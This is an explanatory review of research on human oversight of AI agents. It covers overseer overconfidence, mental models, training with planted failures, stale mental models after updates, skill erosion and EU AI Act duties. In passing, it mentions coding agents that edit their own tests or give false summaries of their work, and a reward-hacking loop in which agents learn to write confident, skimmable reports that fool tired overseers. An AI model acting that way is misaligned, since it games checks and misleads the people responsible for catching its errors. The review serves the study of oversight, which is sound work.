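A study of AI literacy, the ability to understand, use and critically judge AI, also links knowledge with overconfidence. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), people solved 20 logic problems from the US Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT's help. The first experiment had 246 participants. The second had 245 and offered them extra money for accurately estimating their own scores. In both, participants solved about 13 problems on average but thought they had solved about 17.

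AI did not clearly cause this overestimate. In the second experiment, another 207 people worked without ChatGPT and solved fewer problems, but they overestimated their scores by about as much (3.9 points, compared with 3.8 for people who used ChatGPT).

People who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores by more. The correlation was 0.21 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second, so self-rated understanding accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation. Oversight depends more on whether people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones, since ChatGPT had helped to produce both. Fernandes and colleagues measured this by comparing people's confidence in each answer with whether it was correct. In the second experiment, people who claimed more technical understanding were slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (a correlation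 of −0.21). There was no reliable link in the first experiment.

In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The study does not establish that AI literacy causes overconfidence. Participants rated their own AI literacy after taking the logic test, and someone who tends to overrate themselves would probably rate both their AI literacy and their test performance highly, whatever they knew about AI.

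Other research gives reason to doubt these ratings. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, report a mismatch between self-reported and objective measures. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that students' ratings of their own AI knowledge did not predict how they managed their use of a language model or how well they did on a science task. Fernandes and colleagues' results therefore apply to people who think they understand AI, and may not apply to people who have passed a test of it. Overconfidence was also common among the developers who missed silent defects in code, but that study did not measure their knowledge of the agent.

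### Trust in the system

Rismani and colleagues suggest that the structural group may have trusted the assistant too much, perhaps because the explanation made it seem competent. That group rated the assistant easier to use (4.4 out of 5, against 3.9), but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing five such ratings. A few participants also said the explanation made them more confident.

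Other results fit less well with the idea that the explanation made people trust the assistant more. When participants rated whether the suggestions were error-free, the structural group averaged 2.1 out of 5 and the functional group 1.7, so people in both groups generally knew that the assistant made mistakes. Greater trust should also have led people to accept more suggestions, but there was no reliable difference between the groups in how many they accepted.

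The apartment experiments also offer little evidence that trust explains the drop in checking. In the first, people were slightly more confident in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the second, there was no reliable difference in confidence, yet people still corrected the clear models less. Reported trust can also differ from behavior. *Knowing About Knowing* describes a study in which people who considered themselves very familiar with a subject reported more trust in an intelligent assistant but relied on it less.

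### Too much information, or a distracting kind

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the formula overloaded people with numbers, so they overlooked the apartment's odd layout. The effect of the warning fits this explanation, and so does the third experiment, in which people looked at each apartment and estimated its price before the formula could distract them.

The researchers also considered anchoring, in which an earlier number pulls a later estimate towards it. In the first two experiments, people who understood the formula could correctly guess that the model would predict a high price, and that guess stayed on the screen while they gave their own estimate. People who saw a black box seem to have wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they started from a lower number. But in the fourth experiment, participants made no guess about the model's prediction,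 and those without the warning still corrected the clear model less than the black box, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation.

A formula with two features seems too simple to overload people with information. If the amount of information were the problem, the eight-feature formula should have been much worse. In the first experiment, however, the number of features made no reliable difference to how far people corrected the price of the apartment with three bathrooms, although the eight-feature formula did lead to the least accurate estimates for ordinary apartments.

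The formula may instead have drawn attention to the wrong features. Someone using the two-feature version would look at the bathrooms and the floor area, but the prediction was wrong because there was only one bedroom, which that formula leaves out. The warning named both bedrooms and bathrooms, so it would have redirected attention as well as reduced the effects of overload. The experiments can't separate these two explanations.

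Attention might also explain the cover letters. The structural video included examples of how a user's words change the suggestions, and Rismani and colleagues think that participants who saw it may have concentrated on content and paid less attention to grammar. Some of them wrote more detailed instructions for the assistant, but the researchers rated their letters no more relevant, clear or suitable in tone than the others. Records of what participants looked at, or how long they spent reading each suggestion, would be better evidence, but nobody collected them. Similarly, AI auditors that read summaries of earlier conversations followed up the ideas in those summaries and missed other faults.

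### Knowing how a system fails

These results may depend on whether people learned how a system works or how it fails. The structural video covered only how the assistant worked. Drivers whose lessons covered the limits of their cruise control tended to respond better when it failed. The warning in the apartment experiment also told people where the model might go wrong, which led them to correct its predictions more. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* also supports this, since a lesson on AI literacy improved how students managed their use of a language model. However, that lesson may have made them more careful in general instead of teaching them where to expect errors.

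The price formula shows that the two kinds of knowledge overlap. Anyone who saw that each bathroom added $350,000 could work out that the model would overprice a small apartment with three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the formula this way to design their unusual apartments. Participants had the same information but often did not draw the conclusion, so their knowledge was inert, like the pilots' knowledge of the autothrottle. Knowing how a system works may help only people who have the time and skill to work out where it will fail, or who have someone to do that for them.

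Fernandes and colleagues' questionnaire had separate questions about people's ability to judge AI critically. People who scored higher on these questions tended to overestimate their results slightly more (the correlations were 0.10 and 0.14, and only the second was significant), though the correlations were smaller than for technical understanding. If knowing AI's weaknesses protected people from overconfidence, the correlations should have been negative. This is only weak evidence against that idea, because these scores were also self-ratings.

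The distinction also can't explain the central finding, that learning how a system works made people worse at catching its errors. It can only explain why that learning might not help. Participants who watched the functional video or saw a black box weren't taught about failures either, yet they let fewer errors through. In the third apartment experiment, the disadvantage of a clear model disappeared after people had made their own estimates, although they had been told nothing more about how it failed.

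Some knowledge of failures may even reduce checking. In Narayanan and Feigh's storm experiment, participants who received a general explanation of how the AI agents could be inconsistent looked at less information than the others. This is more direct evidence of reduced checking than either the letters or the apartment prices provide. The apartment warning, by contrast, appeared beside the unusual case and named the problem.

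Researchers could test whether learning how a system works itself makes people miss more errors by giving three groups lessons of equal length: one on how the system works, one on where it fails, and one on an unrelated topic. If the first group missed more errors than the third, neither lesson length nor a lack of knowledge about failures could explain the difference, since the third group's lesson would be just as long and would teach nothing about failures. Recording what participants opened and how long they spent on it would show whether they checked less or looked in the wrong places.

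## Training overseers and keeping their mental models current

Organisations can improve overseers' mental models by explaining how a system works, teaching people where it fails or exposing them to its failures during training. Researchers have tested each method, but they mostly measured what people learned or how well they did a task with the system's help. The clearest evidence on whether training helps people catch failures comes from exposing trainees to them.

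### Explaining how the system works

A short lesson can give people a more accurate mental model that lasts for at least several days. In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues had 62 people use AuPair on their own for five days. AuPair was an internet radio station that chose songs and let listeners adjust its choices. Beforehand, everyone had a 15-minute lesson on how to use it, and about half, chosen at random, spent another 15 minutes learning how it worked, including how it decided that two artists were similar.

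Those who had the longer lesson scored higher on a six-question quiz straight afterwards and again five days later. Neither group's average changed reliably over those five days, so using AuPair did not teach people how it worked. It did make the people with only the basic lesson more confident, raising their average rating of their own understanding from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, almost the same as the other group's 5.3. Overseers who have used an agent for a while may therefore not realise that they need training.

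The longer lesson did not reliably make people more satisfied with their playlists. People whose quiz scores rose most over the five days were more likely to feel that adjusting the station was worth the effort, but the change in scores explained only 7 percent of the variation in that feeling. Kulesza and colleagues did not measure failure detection, which would have been difficult because only the listener can say whether a song was a bad choice.

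A year later, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) examined what an explanation should contain. The researchers gave 17 people written explanations of another music recommender, which varied in how truthful and how complete they were. The least truthful ones attributed each choice to a single feature, such as loudness, although the program combined 100 decision trees. Participants with the most truthful and complete explanations had three of the four best mental-model scores, while those with truthful but incomplete ones had some of the worst. The groups had only four or five people each, so this is weak evidence. The single-feature explanations received the three lowest trust ratings. One participant couldn't understand why the program kept going back to loudness.

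Every participant at some point thought the music recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a complete list of its inputs. Overseers could make the same mistake about which files an agent can read, so it is worth asking them which files they think it can read instead of only giving them a list.

Both studies measured understanding, which may not lead to better detection, as the cover-letter study suggests.

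### Teaching where the system fails

Lessons about where a system succeeds and fails should be easier to apply, because they tell people when to rely on it. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) tested such lessons with 150 online workers who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Workers could answer each question themselves or let a simulated AI system answer it. The system was always right on some topics, such as music or football, and always wrong on others.

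Fifty of the workers first practised on nine questions that an algorithm had chosen to represent different topics. After each one they saw the correct answer, the AI system's answer and two contrasting examples, then wrote down a lesson about when to rely on the system. Another 50 had no practice but could see the system's answer before deciding whether to use it, which the taught workers could not. The remaining 50 learned by a different method, which worked less well. These are the average scores, from 0 to 100, for how closely the submitted answers matched the correct ones:

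| | Taught, wrote accurate lessons | Taught, wrote inaccurate lessons | Not taught, saw the system's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.8 | 53.5 | 57.6 |
| Questions left to the AI system | 53.4 | 50.0 | 57.8 |
| Questions the worker answered | 73.9 | 60.6 | 57.6 |

Only 25 of the 50 taught workers wrote accurate lessons. Those 25 scored about nine points higher than the other 25, but people who work out the right lesson may also be better at answering questions. Overall, the taught workers scored about the same as the untaught ones (58.2 against 57.6), but the untaught workers had the advantage of seeing the system's answers.

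The scores on questions left to the AI system better show whether workers could tell when it would be right. The system was right on seven of the 15 test questions, so deferring to it at random would give an average score of about 47%. Workers with accurate lessons averaged 53%, which is not clearly better, even though their lessons were on the screen. Mozannar and colleagues note that people often did not follow their own rules. The teaching gave half the workers a correct mental model, but it did not make them reliably recognise when the system would be wrong.

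*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) describes a more targeted method. A program compares when people relied on an AI system in past cases with when they should have. It looks for groups of similar cases where a simple rule, either to use the system's answer or to ignore it, would prevent the most errors. Suppose overseers wrongly accept 12 changes to shared libraries but would wrongly accept only three if they always checked such changes. A rule to check them would prevent nine errors, so it would be a good candidate for a lesson. The program would not choose a rule that overseers already follow, however often the agent fails in those cases.

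A language model then describes each group. To improve the description, the program finds cases that fit it but are outside the group, and cases inside the group that don't fit it. In one example, a description of motorways at night didn't mention that the roads were nearly empty. The program found a picture of a busy city street at night, and the language model revised the description.

The researchers tested these lessons on people looking for traffic lights in blurred photographs, with 50 in each group. Accuracy was 82.6 percent for people who had the lessons and 77.2 percent for those who did not (p = 0.042). The trained group also used the AI system's answer more often (25.5 percent of the time, against 16.5). In a second task, where GPT-3.5 helped people answer multiple-choice questions, the lessons made no difference. The researchers suggest that people had little to gain from lessons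 on when to rely on GPT-3.5 because it was much better at the task than they were and often expressed uncertainty.

Everyone in these experiments, including the untrained groups, first read a card stating what data the AI system had learned from and what its developers had trained it to do. The improvement on traffic lights was therefore in addition to any benefit from the card. Because everyone read the card, the experiments can't show whether it helped. They also measured overall accuracy, not how often people rejected the system's wrong answers.

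### Exposing trainees to failures

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared warning people about failures with letting them experience some. Twenty-three engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students had already practised without the aid, and they could check its work against gauges and graphs.

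The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should check it. The aid worked perfectly throughout training for one group. For the other group, it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the researchers made sure the students knew about both.

In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80 percent overlooked the fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced missed alarms. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22 and 18 percent, apparently because the warning-only group had learned more from the first miss than from the warning.

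Missed alarms in training did not prepare people for wrong diagnoses. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74 percent of the students followed it, with almost equal shares in the two groups. The training also did not make people check the aid's diagnoses more, as it should have if it had made them more suspicious in general. They seem to have learned specifically that a fault could be present without an alarm. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite arrangement, in which wrong diagnoses in training led people to check diagnoses more thoroughly, but not to look for faults when there was no alarm.

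Training for overseers of coding agents should include an example of each important kind of failure. Someone who has caught an agent editing its tests may look for that again but still believe a false summary of what the agent did. Trainers can include only the failures they know about, so this method offers little protection against new ones.

The benefit can last for at least a couple of hours. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) tested 88 students on a newer version of the simulation. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave every student a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of those 44 followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. In the longest sessions, students who saw the early failure trusted the aid less at first, and their trust partly recovered as it went on working. Throughout,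 they looked at slightly more of the relevant information than the other students did (97 percent, against 92).

Eleven students followed the final wrong diagnosis, though five of them had looked at all the information they needed to reject it. Four of these five seem to have looked without taking in what they saw. A record of which files an overseer opened therefore doesn't prove that the overseer checked them.

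*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent even experts from showing automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. In the experiments on spacecraft faults, some trained students still missed failures, which is consistent with the review if "prevent" means "eliminate". But the experiments also show that the right experience can make such errors much less common.

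### How mental models go out of date

An overseer's mental model can be accurate when training ends and wrong a month later because the agent has changed. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) points out that an update can make an AI system more accurate but its users less successful. This happens when the new version makes errors in situations where people have learned to trust the system.

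Suppose a coding agent does 100 jobs, 20 of which involve shared libraries. The first version gets those 20 wrong and the other 80 right. The overseer has learned this, so they accept the 80 and repair the 20, and all 100 jobs end up correct. An updated version gets 18 of the 20 shared-library jobs and 72 of the other 80 right, which raises the agent's accuracy from 80 to 90 percent. If the overseer still accepts the 80 and repairs the 20, eight errors get through, and the accuracy of the finished work falls from 100 to 92 percent.

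The overseer also wastes time checking the 18 jobs that the agent now does correctly. They may notice this improvement quickly because they still check those jobs, but they are less likely to notice the eight new errors, which are in work they no longer check.

One measure of an update's compatibility is the share of jobs the old version got right that the new version still gets right. Here it is 72 out of 80, or 90 percent. Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary training methods did not produce compatible updates in three high-stakes areas. They propose penalizing new errors when retraining a system. Developers can adjust the penalty to choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility.

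A company that buys its agent can't change how the developers train it, but it can keep a set of old jobs, rerun them on each new version and tell overseers which ones now fail. Overseers also need to know when the agent's surroundings change. If the company gives the invoice agent permission to edit its tests, an overseer who still believes it can't will be wrong, even though the agent itself hasn't changed.

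### When a system gets worse without warning

Overseers may not notice even a drastic change in a system if nobody tells them about it. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) reports a randomised trial in which an AI system helped 48 physicians classify heart sounds. The researchers reduced the system's reliability in steps from 90 percent to 60, then 50 and finally zero. Neely (2026) summarises the results in *A human in the loop is not a control*.

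The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 percent to about 58 percent. Only six of them (12.5 percent) mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse, and 37.5 percent said so when the researchers asked directly.

In the last stage, the AI system was always wrong, so the physicians could be right only by disagreeing with it. They did this more than half the time, yet most did not report that the system had deteriorated. They may have treated each disagreement as a separate difficult case. An overseer who corrects one mistake after another could likewise fail to notice that the agent has changed.

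One group of physicians had to make their own judgement before seeing the AI system's answer. Researchers often propose this to stop people from following a system uncritically, but it did not improve the physicians' performance. In the last stage, this group was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for physicians who saw the system's answer first. With so few physicians, that difference may be due to chance. The researchers had also deliberately mismatched the sounds and images in this stage, which may have made the physicians' first judgements less reliable.

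The trial tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, and 38 percent of the physicians were still in training. The AI system also failed much more abruptly than most systems do in practice. A slower decline might be even harder to notice, although people would have more time to discover it in other ways. The paper suggests that organisations watch for patterns across thousands of decisions, which no individual reviewer could see.

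### Whether overseeing agents erodes skill

Overseers may also become worse at their job even if the agent doesn't change. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". An overseer needs to know the task, think critically and keep track of what the agent is doing, but gets less practice at all three when the agent does most of the work. This extends Bainbridge's argument that industrial plant operators who take over in an emergency need to be more skilled than average.

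Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired overseers approve any report that reads well, training will favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed reports, which in turn make careful checking less likely. This would be a form of reward hacking in which the overseer's approval is the flawed measure.

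*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites studies that link long-term use of AI to lost skills and weaker critical thinking, and one that found less brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. It also cites developers who reported losing touch with the code they have to review. This evidence makes the argument plausible, but this is a position paper with no new experiment. Reduced brain connectivity during a writing task doesn't show that someone will miss an agent's errors later. Better evidence would come from measuring how well the same people catch agents' failures before and after months of overseeing agents.

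Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise and follow as they happen. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, but they don't rule it out. Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. The researchers partly agree, but argue that overseers need skill and attention to use such tools, and may be losing both.

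They recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. For example, the invoice agent's overseer might repair a currency error by hand every few weeks. Kessel and Wickens provide some support for this, having found that people who had controlled a system by hand were better at detecting its failures. Manual practice also differs from lessons about the agent because it maintains the task skill that an overseer needs to recognise sound work.

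### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output and watch for anomalies. They must also stay alert to automation bias and be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output.

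The system's developer has to decide which oversight measures are appropriate. According to the seminar report by Langer and colleagues, the developer can build these measures into the system or leave them to the organisation that uses it, which follows the developer's instructions. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. People who use an AI system privately have no such duty. EU lawmakers have changed the Act's timetable, so organisations need to check when these duties apply to their systems.

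Article 14 does not specify how to test overseers' understanding of a system, what score they need or whether they need retesting after an update. The legal experts at the seminar also thought it was unclear when oversight counts as effective, especially for more autonomous agents. A training certificate might show that overseers once learned about a system's limits, but not that they can recognise a failure today.

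### A practical sequence

An organisation could combine the methods above into four steps. The evidence for them varies, and most of it comes from systems much simpler than a coding agent:

| Step | What to do for the invoice agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit | Ask overseers what earned the agent its reward, which files it can edit and which jobs it is likely to get wrong | Good evidence that this reveals false beliefs, but little that it improves detection by itself |
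| Correct | Teach the situations in which overseers wrongly trust or distrust the agent, with practice and feedback | Mixed: lessons improved decisions about traffic lights but not about multiple-choice questions |
| Test on planted failures | Mix faulty changes with sound ones and count both misses and false alarms | Experiencing failures improved detection in two small simulator studies, but only for the kind of failure people had met |
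| Repeat after each update | Run old jobs on the new version, explain what has changed and test overseers again | A sound argument from Bansal and colleagues, but no direct test of retraining |

The third step, planting errors for overseers to find, measures detection and gives overseers experience of failures. Neely recommends it to any executive who relies on human oversight as a safeguard. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an overseer who misses planted errors should take a break, move to other work or have more training. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to judge people's performance. Overseers might learn to spot planted errors without getting better at finding real ones, so the organisation should keep changing the errors it plants. It also has to remove every planted error before the code goes into use.

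One short test is not enough to judge an individual. Suppose the organisation plants ten failures and sets the pass mark at seven. An overseer who catches 80 percent of such failures in the long run will fail about 12 percent of the time, and one who catches only half will pass about 17 percent of the time. Combining results from several tests, or from a whole team, is more reliable and can also show which kinds of failure people miss most often, so the organisation knows what to teach next.

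Some agents change so often that fully retraining overseers after every update would be impractical. The organisation could rerun old jobs on each new version and use the results to decide how much training overseers need. If the new version fails only where the old one did, a short notice may be enough. If it fails on jobs that overseers have stopped checking, they need to know before they accept any more of its work.
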